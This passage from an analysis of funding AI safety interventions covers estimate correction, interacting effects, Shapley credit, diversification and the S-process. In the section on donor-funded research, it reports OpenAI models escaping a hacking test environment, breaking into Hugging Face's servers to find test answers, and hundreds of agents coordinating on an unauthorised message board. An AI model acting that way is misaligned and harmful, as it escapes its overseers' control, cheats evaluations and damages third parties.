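In titotal's simulation, the weight is 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a well-studied one. With this correction, the funder picks a well-studied charity 90% of the time and makes the right choice between the two groups 75% of the time.

The same method works on the logarithms of the illustrative figures. Suppose the prior has a median of 0.5 microdooms per $1 million and a log standard deviation of 1.4. The estimate for alignment research is as uncertain as the prior, so each gets half the weight, and the adjusted median is √(2 × 0.5) = 1. The remaining variance is w × σ², or 0.98, which makes the mean e^0.49, or 1.6. The estimate for international coordination gets a weight of only 0.2. Its median stays at 0.5 because the prior has the same median, but its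 range narrows and its mean falls to 1.1.

| Intervention | Weight on the estimate | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.50 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Compute governance | 0.31 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| International coordination | 0.20 | 25 | 1.1 |
| National regulation | 0.31 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Voluntary commitments | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order changes again. Alignment research moves from third place to first, and international coordination falls from first to third, just behind compute governance. The highest mean is now about three times the lowest, down from 47 times.

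Estimates that share errors need a weaker correction. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the estimates always err together, it is too high 50% of the time, so choosing the higher one introduces no bias. Modellers comparing AI safety interventions should therefore set aside the uncertainty about AI risk, which the estimates share, and correct only for what remains. If that uncertainty accounts for a log standard deviation of 1.2, the weight on the estimates for alignment research and voluntary commitments rises from 0.50 to 0.79. The tenfold gap between their medians then shrinks to sixfold. With the correction for independent errors, it would shrink to threefold.

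### The prior is also a guess

The obvious objection is that the correction needs a prior, and it is unclear where to get one. Ben-Haim raises this against Smith and Winkler's method, and titotal lists several practical obstacles. Nobody observes the true effects of interventions, so nobody knows how widely they vary. The size of the errors is just as hard to know, and the most extreme results depend on the exact shape of both distributions. A bad correction could make the estimates worse. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities and has far better evidence than anyone in AI safety, makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse. It does discount some uncertain results individually. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13.

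An estimate can also be corrected twice for the same doubt. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a general adjustment on top of GiveWell's discount, because the discount already allows for the chance that a trial's result was lucky. Similarly, if a modeller has already lowered an estimate because it seemed too good to be true, pulling it towards a prior repeats the correction.

In the illustration, the intervention that ranks first depends on the prior. The table gives each intervention's mean under four priors and without a prior.

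| Prior median and log standard deviation | Alignment | Compute | International | Regulation | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 1.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 and 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| No prior | 5.3 | 6.8 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

A funder who thinks most AI safety work does very little should favour alignment research, because its estimate is precise enough to count against that belief. A funder who expects such work to do a lot of good will put international coordination first, because its estimate is too uncertain to lower that expectation much.

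Leaving out the prior is also an assumption, and a less believable one. The last row is what the formula gives as the prior becomes infinitely wide. Under such a prior, an intervention that averts a million microdooms per $1 million is as plausible as one that averts a single microdoom. But a million microdooms is a 100% risk, which hardly anyone believes $1 million could remove. Even a rough prior that rules out such results is better than none. This argument doesn't justify any particular prior, so a modeller should publish the results for several.

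With enough comparable estimates, an analyst can infer the prior from the estimates themselves, by comparing their actual spread with the spread that error alone would produce. Gelman and two colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2007. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more flexible version, for sets of experiments, that can pull some results towards the average more strongly than others.

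The logarithms of the five illustrative medians have a standard deviation of 0.84, while their errors have standard deviations between 1.4 and 2.8. Independent errors of that size would usually scatter the medians more widely even if all five interventions were equally good. The medians are made up, so they can't show anything about the real interventions, and shared errors would also keep estimates close together. But if real estimates looked like this, the method would give no evidence that the interventions differ.

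A funder may still be able to trust part of a ranking. Gu and Koenker (2023), in the supplement to *Invidious Comparisons*, criticise the "league table mentality" of ranking schools, hospitals and sports teams in a single order when anyone could justify at most a partial one. In the illustration, voluntary commitments come last under every prior in the table, but whether alignment research or international coordination comes first depends on the prior.

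## Effects that depend on one another

Even a funder with a perfect prior treats each estimate as fixed when working down a list of interventions. This ignores how a new law could change the value of alignment research, or a research discovery the value of regulation. Adding the estimates together is correct only if each intervention does the same amount of good with or without the others.

The illustrative policies break this rule mildly. On their own, effective compute controls would lower existential risk from 10% to 8%, a verified agreement from 10% to 5%, and an enforced law from 10% to 9%. These cuts add up to 8 percentage points. But if each policy removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains, all three together leave 10% × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.6%. That is a cut of 6.4 points, so the sum is a quarter too high.

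In a model of three AI companies racing one another, two safety measures together reduce risk by much less than the sum of their separate effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from the same 75% risk as the scenarios for pauses. The risk falls to 53.6% if every company raises the share of its compute that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, and to 5.8% under a common rule that sets one pace for all three. Added together, these cuts come to 90.6 points, more than the whole risk. With both measures the risk is 4.1%, so the extra safety research removes 21.4 points without the rule but only 1.7 points with it. The rule is extreme, since it all but stops research on more capable models. A milder rule that delays such models by at most 12 months leaves a risk of 47%.

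Effects can also grow when others join in. If one company in the model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls by 18 points. If the other two then slow to the same pace, the risk falls by another 51 points, or about 26 per company. Limited behavioural evidence suggests that restraint depends on rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants considered their opponent's last move when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Companies have far more at stake than the players did, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

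### A method and a rule that need each other

A safety method lowers risk only if developers use it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the common assumption that a developer will give up only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety. Developers may voluntarily adopt a method that reduces usefulness slightly, but may need a legal requirement to adopt one that reduces it a lot. Such a requirement achieves little if nobody knows how to make the systems safe.

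Suppose a research programme has a 50% chance of producing a method, and a campaign has a 40% chance of producing a rule that compels its use. Together, the method and the rule would cut existential risk by 5 percentage points, but either one alone would do nothing. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1 point. It would be zero if either the research or the campaign were missing, so each has a counterfactual effect of 1 point. Adding the two effects gives 2 points, which is twice the expected gain.

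The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could join. Whichever of the research and the campaign comes first adds nothing, and the other adds the full point. Each programme therefore gets half a point.

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should maximise their Shapley value per dollar instead of their counterfactual effect. In his example, twenty people can each do a separate project worth 10 units, or they can all work on a joint project worth 100 units that needs every one of them. Each person's counterfactual effect is 100 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so they all join and produce 100 units instead of 200. Their Shapley values are 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so maximising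 Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work. A reader replied that the Shapley value helps to assign credit and judge track records, but that funders deciding what to support should model counterfactuals better.

For the next dollar, the reader is right. The table varies the chances in the example.

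| Chance of a method | Chance of a rule | Credit for each programme | Gain from one more percentage point on the method | Gain from one more percentage point on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.020 points | 0.025 points |
| 90% | 10% | 0.225 points | 0.005 points | 0.045 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0.225 points | 0.045 points | 0.005 points |

The two programmes always share the credit equally, but when a method is likely and a rule is not, improving the odds of the rule does nine times as much good as improving the odds of the method by the same amount. The better choice also depends on cost. If another $10 million would raise the chance of a method by two percentage points or the chance of a rule by one, research is the better use of the money in the top row, because it gains 0.040 points rather than 0.025.

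Whether the Shapley share leads to the right decision also depends on what others have already spent. Suppose each programme costs $3 billion and a funder would pay up to $5 billion for the one-point gain. Funding both would cost $6 billion, which is more than the gain is worth to the funder. Each programme's half share is worth $2.5 billion, less than its cost, so a funder who went by it would correctly fund neither. But if someone else has already paid for the campaign, funding the research would secure the whole gain for $3 billion, and a funder who went by the half share would wrongly refuse.

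The shares also depend on how an analyst groups the participants. In Sempere's example, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring 500,000 more people to a government's vaccination clinics. The charity's Shapley cost is $0.40 per vaccination if the government counts as one participant, but $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. A campaign for a law would likewise look less cost-effective, for the same work, if an analyst counted the legislature, the governor and the regulator separately.

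The effects of compute governance and alignment research also depend on each other. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), whether cheaper compute makes AI safer depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with compute. Research that lets developers turn compute into safety more efficiently could therefore change whether a policy that raises chip prices helps or harms safety.

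### When someone else would have done the work

Counterfactual credits can also add up to less than the total effect. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either man had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero.

According to an argument from September 2026, much donor-funded safety research is in this position. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, because failures damage their brands and bring lawsuits and regulation. They will pay for safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor funds work that is commercially useful to the companies, they can spend less on it themselves, and total spending on it hardly changes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies increasingly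 do safety research themselves. This makes the argument more plausible, but doesn't show that they would have done any particular project if donors hadn't funded it.

The argument continues that visible failures make companies, voters and governments more aware of the danger and lead them to put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, and awareness fades. Research that prevents such failures may therefore weaken public pressure for regulation. This feedback works only while AI systems are too weak to take over, because once they can, a failure might leave nobody to respond.

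The main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their guardrails reduced. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own models. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

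In the following weeks OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. If a donor had paid for better isolation of the test environment in June, the attack might not have happened, and OpenAI might not have made its request. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack raised the chance of an enforced national law by five percentage points, and that the law would lower existential risk by one percentage point. Preventing the attack would then have meant losing a risk reduction of 500 microdooms, the same amount that $250 million of alignment research averts at the illustrative rate. But if there was an 80% chance that a similar incident would soon have had the same effect anyway, the loss would be only 100 microdooms.

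One attack can't show that the feedback is reliable. Even its proponent expects it to work slowly and unevenly, and a government may react too little or too much. Preventing a small failure could also help or hurt overall, since that failure might have prompted work that prevents a larger one later. The commercial half of the argument also has exceptions. Companies have less reason to fund research that protects against extinction but not against lawsuits, and people who care about existential risk may do a job better than whoever the company would otherwise hire.

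The September argument favours policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties. For a ranking, the most important objection is that companies can offset lobbying too, by spending more against it. The reply is that opposing lobbying costs companies money, whereas funding research they would otherwise have paid for saves them money. The reply also relies on public distrust of technology companies and on advocates having the truth on their side, which is harder to count on. A modeller should therefore apply offsets to both research and advocacy. If companies would have done three quarters of the research anyway, the illustrative figure for alignment research falls from 2 microdooms per $1 million to 0.5, the same as for regulation. If they also cancel half the effect of a campaign, the figure for regulation falls to 0.25, again below alignment research.

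### When safety makes developers bolder

The earlier deployment example showed that safety research can raise total risk by leading developers to take more risks, as some drivers did when cars improved. *notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this response from crowding out, in which developers do less safety work of their own, and works out when the added risk-taking outweighs the benefit of the research.

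In the post's model, others do an amount S of safety work, and then a developer chooses the capability C of the system it builds. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the system, and catastrophe at zero. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S − k is negative. The table uses k = 1 and assumes the developer can't build, or has no use for, anything above C = 3.

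| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

At first, safety work lowers the chance of survival because it makes dangerous systems worth building. Once the developer is building everything it wants, more safety work can only raise that chance. Aircraft safety has had similar effects. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Now that flying is common, making aircraft safer saves lives.

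A commenter on the post thinks AI companies already resemble the bottom of the table, because safety worries barely restrain them. The post's author mostly agrees about the present, but expects more restraint, and so more restraint to lose, when systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter adds that much current research would still be valuable then, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are, and the developer most likely to press ahead is the one who underestimates them.

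No one seems to have measured this response directly among AI companies. The post's author expects it to be partial in most cases, since safety improvements elsewhere usually do some good and people take time to adjust. In Gan's model of the race, when safety research becomes more productive, companies offset 26% to 34% of the gain by speeding up. If research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a more reasonable starting point than zero.

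### Pledges that delay laws and pledges that prepare them

Voluntary commitments may make a law seem unnecessary. The best evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after learning what companies might do voluntarily. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry took part.

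The number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. In Malhotra's (2019) simulations, based on the experiments, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 16% when all companies made a weak promise, such as using 30% recycled plastic, and to 4% when all made a strong one. An industry can therefore gain most of the political benefit from a weak promise. The White House accord may pose the same danger, since Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

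Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* tested support for laws requiring practices that companies had already adopted, such as selling cage-free eggs. Company announcements could raise public support for such laws, although the effect depended on people's political views.

The two results are compatible if a pledge makes a law that copies it more likely to pass and a stricter law less likely. California fits this pattern, since the state turned existing safety frameworks into legal duties after its governor vetoed a broader bill. But that is only one case, and the experiments measured support for environmental and consumer rules, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an AI law would pass.

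Even a very small effect on legislation could decide whether a programme to make companies keep their pledges is worth funding. The illustrative $10 million programme averts 2 microdooms. The illustrative national law would lower risk by one percentage point, so if the programme lowered the chance of that law passing by 0.02 percentage points, it would cancel its own benefit. If it raised the chance by the same amount, its benefit would double.

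### Modelling packages

Modeling these effects requires estimating the risk under combinations of measures, including how companies and governments respond to each one. To extend the method-and-rule example in this way, suppose that when no law requires a working method, companies adopt it 30% of the time without safety pledges and 40% with them. The other illustrative inputs stay the same.

| Package | Expected cut in risk |
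|---|---|
| Research alone | 0.75 points |
| Law campaign and pledges, without research | 0 |
| Research and pledges | 1.00 points |
| Research and law campaign | 1.45 points |
| All three | 1.60 points |
| All three, if pledges lower the chance of a law from 40% to 30% | 1.45 points |

The pledges add 0.25 points to research alone and 0.15 points to research with a law campaign. They add nothing if there is no method to adopt, or if they delay the law as much as in the last row. A funder therefore cannot use a single figure for pledges in all four cases.

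In each draw of a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller would sample whether researchers find a method, whether the law passes and how companies react, and then use the risk for that combination. Running every package of interventions on the same draws shows what one more intervention adds to those already in place. If a funder can either support or leave out each of five interventions, there are 32 possible packages, too many to estimate carefully. The modeller should therefore concentrate on the few packages that someone might fund and on interactions strong enough to change the choice.

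The starting risk has to match the package as well. Gan cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that also comes to 75%, but it applies to a rapid takeoff with almost no safety effort. A modeller who uses that figure for a world with a strict safety law would credit the next research grant with removing risk that the law had already removed.

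## When uncertainty is a reason to spread the money

A funder who has settled on a package still has to decide how much each part of it gets. A funder who wants to avert as many expected microdooms as possible should give the next dollar to the intervention with the highest mean, even when the ranges are wide, because the mean already reflects their width. Many people's instinct in that case is to give something to everything, but Tomasik, who writes about how to do the most good, points out that dividing a donation lowers its expected value unless the charities do exactly equal good per dollar.

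If we treat the illustrative medians as known values, $1 million averts 2 microdooms in alignment research and 0.8 in compute governance. A funder with $10 million then averts 20 microdooms by spending it all on alignment research, or 14 by splitting it evenly. Uncertainty about which intervention is better doesn't by itself justify averting six fewer.

### Diminishing returns

The most solid reason is that the next dollar does less good as funding grows. Suppose alignment research already receives $500 million a year and compute governance $50 million, and that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. If a funder adds $x million a year to alignment research and $y million to compute governance, the next $1 million averts

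**2 × 500 ÷ (500 + x)** microdooms in alignment research, and

**0.8 × 50 ÷ (50 + y)** microdooms in compute governance.

The first expression falls to 0.8 only when x reaches 750, so compute governance should get nothing until alignment research has received $750 million. With $1 billion a year to spend, the funder gives about $990 million to alignment research and $10 million to compute governance. At that split, the next $1 million averts 0.67 microdooms in either area.

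Even then, splitting the money gains almost nothing. With the split, each year's $1 billion averts about 1,099 microdooms, only 0.6 more than if all of it had gone to alignment research. An equal split would avert 789, or 28% fewer.

Compute governance gets so little because its existing funding, or base, is small. Under logarithmic returns, doubling its $50 million averts about 28 microdooms, while doubling the $500 million for alignment research averts 693, or about 25 times as many. The best allocation divides total funding, old and new, between alignment research and compute governance in the same 25 to 1 ratio. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

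| Change to the example | What alignment research gets first | Compute governance's part of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $750 million | $10 million |
| Compute governance already gets $500 million | $750 million | $71 million |
| Alignment research already gets only $50 million | $75 million | $264 million |
| First-dollar values are 1.6 and 1.1, the means after correction towards the prior | $227 million | $50 million |
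| The next dollar's value falls with the square of total funding | $291 million | $42 million |

The second and third rows change the base but keep the value of the first dollar fixed. In the earlier formula for alignment research, a larger base also lowers that value. If the field spends $2 billion a year, the next $1 million averts only 0.5 microdooms, and the funding order reverses. Compute governance then gets the first $30 million, and $67 million in total out of the full $1 billion. A funder therefore can't tell which field to fund first without knowing how much companies spend on safety.

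The last row may favor compute governance too much. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* doubts, on empirical and theoretical grounds, that returns to philanthropy fall faster than logarithmically.

None of this matters much to a small donor. Giving $1 million to alignment research lowers the value of the next $1 million from 2 microdooms to 1.996, still far above 0.8. Kuhn explains in *How many causes should you give to?* that most charities are so large that a donor's ten-thousandth dollar does about as much good as the first. *Philanthropic diversification* makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities. Very small charities are common in AI safety, where $1 million could double the budget of a small research group. Someone giving that much may have good reason to support several groups, but they can all be in the same field.

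Many donors who each give to one charity can also produce a varied portfolio together. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes donors funding the best charity until it can't use more money, then moving on to the next. This works only if donors can see what others have given. Otherwise, a thousand donors who read the same ranking on the same day may all fund the same group.

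Large funders, unlike small ones, should expect to split their money, though perhaps less than they do. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (Dickens, 2016) argues that even a large foundation should concentrate on a few causes, because returns in the best ones are unlikely to fall fast enough to justify funding many. The example supports this, since a budget of a billion dollars a year is only just large enough to justify funding a second field.

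### Jones's model of what society should spend

For a whole society, money for safety competes with everything else people could buy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out when the next dollar of safety spending stops being worth more than a dollar of ordinary consumption. In the model, spending x lowers a one-time risk of extinction along the curve

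**risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),**

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. The main case has a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With a life valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The risk would fall to 0.67%.

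Jones also derives when a society should spend nothing, which is approximately when

**ξ × T × W < 1.**

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%. Compute governance gets nothing in the allocation example for the same reason, which is that even the first dollar does more good elsewhere.

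Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Increasing the maximum risk from 2% to 10% raised the average budget to 20.7% of GDP and cut the share of runs with a zero budget to 12.8%.

The 8.1% is an average of the budgets for societies that each know their own risk and how well their spending works, but a real society has to pick one budget without knowing either. Solving for that single budget with Jones's equations and ranges gives about 10.6% of GDP, because the runs in which spending does a lot of good outweigh those in which it is wasteful. A one-in-three chance that the right budget is zero is therefore no reason to spend less than 8.1%.

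Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction. But both papers have to assume how effective the spending is. Jones treats ξ as unknown, with every value from 0 to 99% equally likely. The model also treats safety spending as a single good, so it can help set the size of the budget but not decide how to divide it.

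### Aversion to risk

Investors spread their money because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. People disagree about whether a donor should feel the same way about other people's lives.

Rethink Priorities has tested how several kinds of caution change the value of work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. One gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, and another to the possibility that the donor's own money achieves nothing or does harm. A third, ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of gambles whose odds are unclear. The comparison included two existential risk projects, a risky one with a larger expected effect and a more conservative one with better odds of doing some good.

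For a donor with no aversion to risk, both projects did between 5 and 100 times as much good as the best alternative if their effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. They also ranked highest for a donor especially concerned about the worst outcomes. For a donor slightly averse to achieving nothing, the risky project was worse than keeping the money, but the conservative one was still better. With moderate aversion, the conservative project was also worse than keeping the money.

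If the choice is between saving 10 people for certain and a small chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximises expected lives takes the gamble once the chance exceeds 1%. Someone slightly risk-averse might hold out for 3%, and in one of the models that is enough to make them reject every existential risk project in the comparison. A person described as "risk-averse" may therefore put anything from nearly all of their money to none of it into existential risk.

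These results compare individual interventions, and Rethink Priorities left portfolios for later work. For existential risk, caution about how the world turns out may not be a reason to spread the money. If the only outcomes that matter are survival and catastrophe, anyone who prefers survival, however cautious, wants the highest possible chance of it, and so would rather avert 20 microdooms than 14. Caution can still change the choice if a programme might do harm, or if the funder cares about having personally made a difference.

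In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that donors should not be cautious with other people's welfare and should maximise expected welfare. He accepts that there may be other reasons to give to several charities, but thinks the most persuasive apply to large grantmakers rather than individuals. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak disagrees, arguing that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide the money.

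This example shows what a funder gives up by being averse to ambiguity. Suppose alignment is either tractable or intractable. If it is tractable, $1 million of research averts 4 microdooms and $1 million of policy work averts 0.5. If it is intractable, the research averts none and the policy work averts 1.5.

| Use of the money | Alignment tractable | Alignment intractable | Average at even odds |
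|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| All policy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20% research, 80% policy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A funder who distrusts the even odds and wants the best guaranteed result chooses the last row. On average, that choice averts 0.8 fewer microdooms per $1 million than research alone would, a reduction of two fifths. Snowden's view seems better for a funder who believes the odds are about even, because the people at risk bear the loss that comes with reassuring the funder. A funder with no idea of the odds is in a different position, because the average of 2 then depends on a made-up probability.

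### Paying to find out

Uncertainty can also justify a small grant whose main product is information. In the same illustration, a funder with $100 million who can't learn anything should spend it all on research, for an average of 200 microdooms. Now suppose a $5 million pilot would reveal whether alignment is tractable. The funder spends the remaining $95 million on research if it is and on policy if it isn't. The average rises to

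**95 × (4 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 261 microdooms.**

Even if the pilot did no direct good, it would be worth up to $27 million.

The pilot is useful only if it is accurate enough to change the decision. Policy beats research only if the chance that alignment is tractable falls below 30%. A pilot that is right 70% of the time can lower that chance only to 30%, so it can't make policy the better choice. At 90% accuracy, the average is 238 microdooms.

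The answer also has to arrive in time. If the funder holds back the $95 million while waiting, and the money becomes 20% less effective each year, a perfect answer after one year is still barely worth the wait, with an average of 209 microdooms. After two years the average falls to 167, which is worse than spending everything on research at the start. The Center for AI Safety's student model uses the same 20% discount. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years will therefore find few experiments worth waiting for.

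Funders learn much more from some kinds of work than from others. A research group can show within months whether a method works on current models, but a funder learns almost nothing from a failed treaty campaign, and spreading small grants over many campaigns would not change that. A pilot justifies a small grant only until the results are in. The funder should then move the money, so a portfolio that stays the same year after year probably wasn't designed for learning.

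### Different values and worldviews

Two people can agree on every fact and still rank programmes differently because they disagree about whose lives count. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, developed a policy for this problem. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described it in 2016 as worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of values and broad beliefs, for example that animals matter a great deal or that the long-run future matters most. The foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

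Giving each view its own budget avoids a problem with averaging life-years across views. The two illustrative programmes cost the same, but one lowers existential risk and the other makes a disaster that kills half of humanity less likely. The disaster programme secures about 13 million more life-years if only people alive today count, while the existential risk programme secures about 8.2 billion more if future generations count too. A funder who averages across the two views should therefore choose the existential risk programme if the view that counts future generations has more than about a 0.16% chance of being right. Averaging favours the view with the largest numbers almost regardless of how plausible it is.

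Critics object that the size of each budget is arbitrary, and that fixed budgets waste opportunities. Suppose a foundation budgets $100 million a year for each of two worldviews. In the first year, one has excellent projects that achieve 3 units of good per $1 million by its own standards, and the other has mediocre ones that achieve 1. In the second year their positions reverse. With fixed budgets, each worldview's projects achieve 400 units over the two years. If the foundation instead spends both budgets on the excellent projects each year, as a loan from one worldview to the other, each worldview's projects achieve 600, provided the excellent projects can absorb the money. But to allow such loans, the foundation needs a rate of exchange between the worldviews, which separate budgets were meant to avoid.

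Giving What We Can rejects a more everyday version of the idea, which is to support one charity against disease, one against crime and one against poverty because all three matter. It argues that a person can care about all three and still find one easier to make progress on at the moment. This is a good reply to someone whose values are settled, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure what counts as progress.

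Uncertainty about how many future people to count is often a weak reason to spread money within AI safety, because the answer usually doesn't change the ranking of programmes that reduce the same risk over the same period. It matters more for a long pause in AI development, which may look excellent to someone who counts future generations and harmful to someone who counts only people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for better medicine. Splitting the budget could mean paying one group to campaign for a pause and another to campaign against it. Alignment research that lowers the risk without delaying AI is valuable on both views, so funding it may be a better compromise than funding both campaigns.

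Other disagreements called differences in worldview are about facts, such as how soon dangerous AI will arrive. A funder can assign probabilities to the possible answers and average over them in the usual way.

### Programmes that fail together

A portfolio protects a funder only if its parts fail under different conditions. Compute controls, a treaty and a national law all need a government willing to restrain AI developers. Suppose there is a 40% chance of such a government, and each policy would then have a 50% chance of success, which makes its overall chance 20%. If the three policies were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one succeeded. Because they all depend on the same government, the chance is 35%.

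Adding a fourth policy campaign of the same kind raises the chance of at least one success only to 37.5%, and adding more can't raise it above 40%. Adding a research programme with an independent 20% chance of success instead raises it to 48%. Five such campaigns have a 39% chance of at least one success, while two campaigns and the research programme have a 44% chance.

Correlation between the interventions' successes matters even to a risk-neutral funder if one success would be enough, because a second would then add little. If the effects add up, correlation doesn't change the expected total, so it matters only to a risk-averse funder.

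Some shared causes of failure are harmless. If the risk from AI turns out to be tiny, all five illustrative interventions avert few microdooms, but humanity needed little protection anyway. An early arrival of dangerous AI is much worse, because it would make student programmes, treaties and new laws useless all at once, when the danger was greatest. To guard against this, a funder would have to support something that works quickly, such as safety methods that companies could adopt within months.

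### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, applies several of these ideas in its S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators called recommenders each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding, rather than ranking the applicants. In one earlier round, a recommender set the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. Holding the money for a later round was also an option.

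Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For group B, the value starts at 6 and reaches zero at $300,000. Group A gets the first $80,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6. If the recommender has $200,000 to give, A ends up with about $114,000 and B with $86,000. The allocation example uses the same rule, but the value falls much faster here because the recipients are single organisations.

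In that earlier round, software then acted for each recommender in turn, giving $1,000 at a time to the applicant that recommender thought could use it best. An applicant could therefore get money because one recommender was enthusiastic, without general agreement. Tallinn draws curves for how much money to entrust to each recommender.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, a main track and two focused on freedom and fairness. The fund also created a "synthetic mean recommender" by averaging all the recommenders' curves. The tracks often gave very different amounts to the same organisation.

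| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

The gaps probably exaggerate the disagreement. If the software still alternates between tracks, one track's grant to an organisation lowers the value of the next dollar there for the others, so a track may give nothing to an organisation its evaluators rate highly because another track has already funded it. But the freedom track recommended $13.99 million and the fairness track only $1.8 million, when $2 million to $4 million was expected from each. The choice of evaluators, and of how much to trust each, clearly shaped the portfolio.

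Most of the money still went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The fund spread its grants over dozens of organisations, mainly within AI, as one would expect if returns fall quickly as a small group gets more money but slowly as a whole field does.

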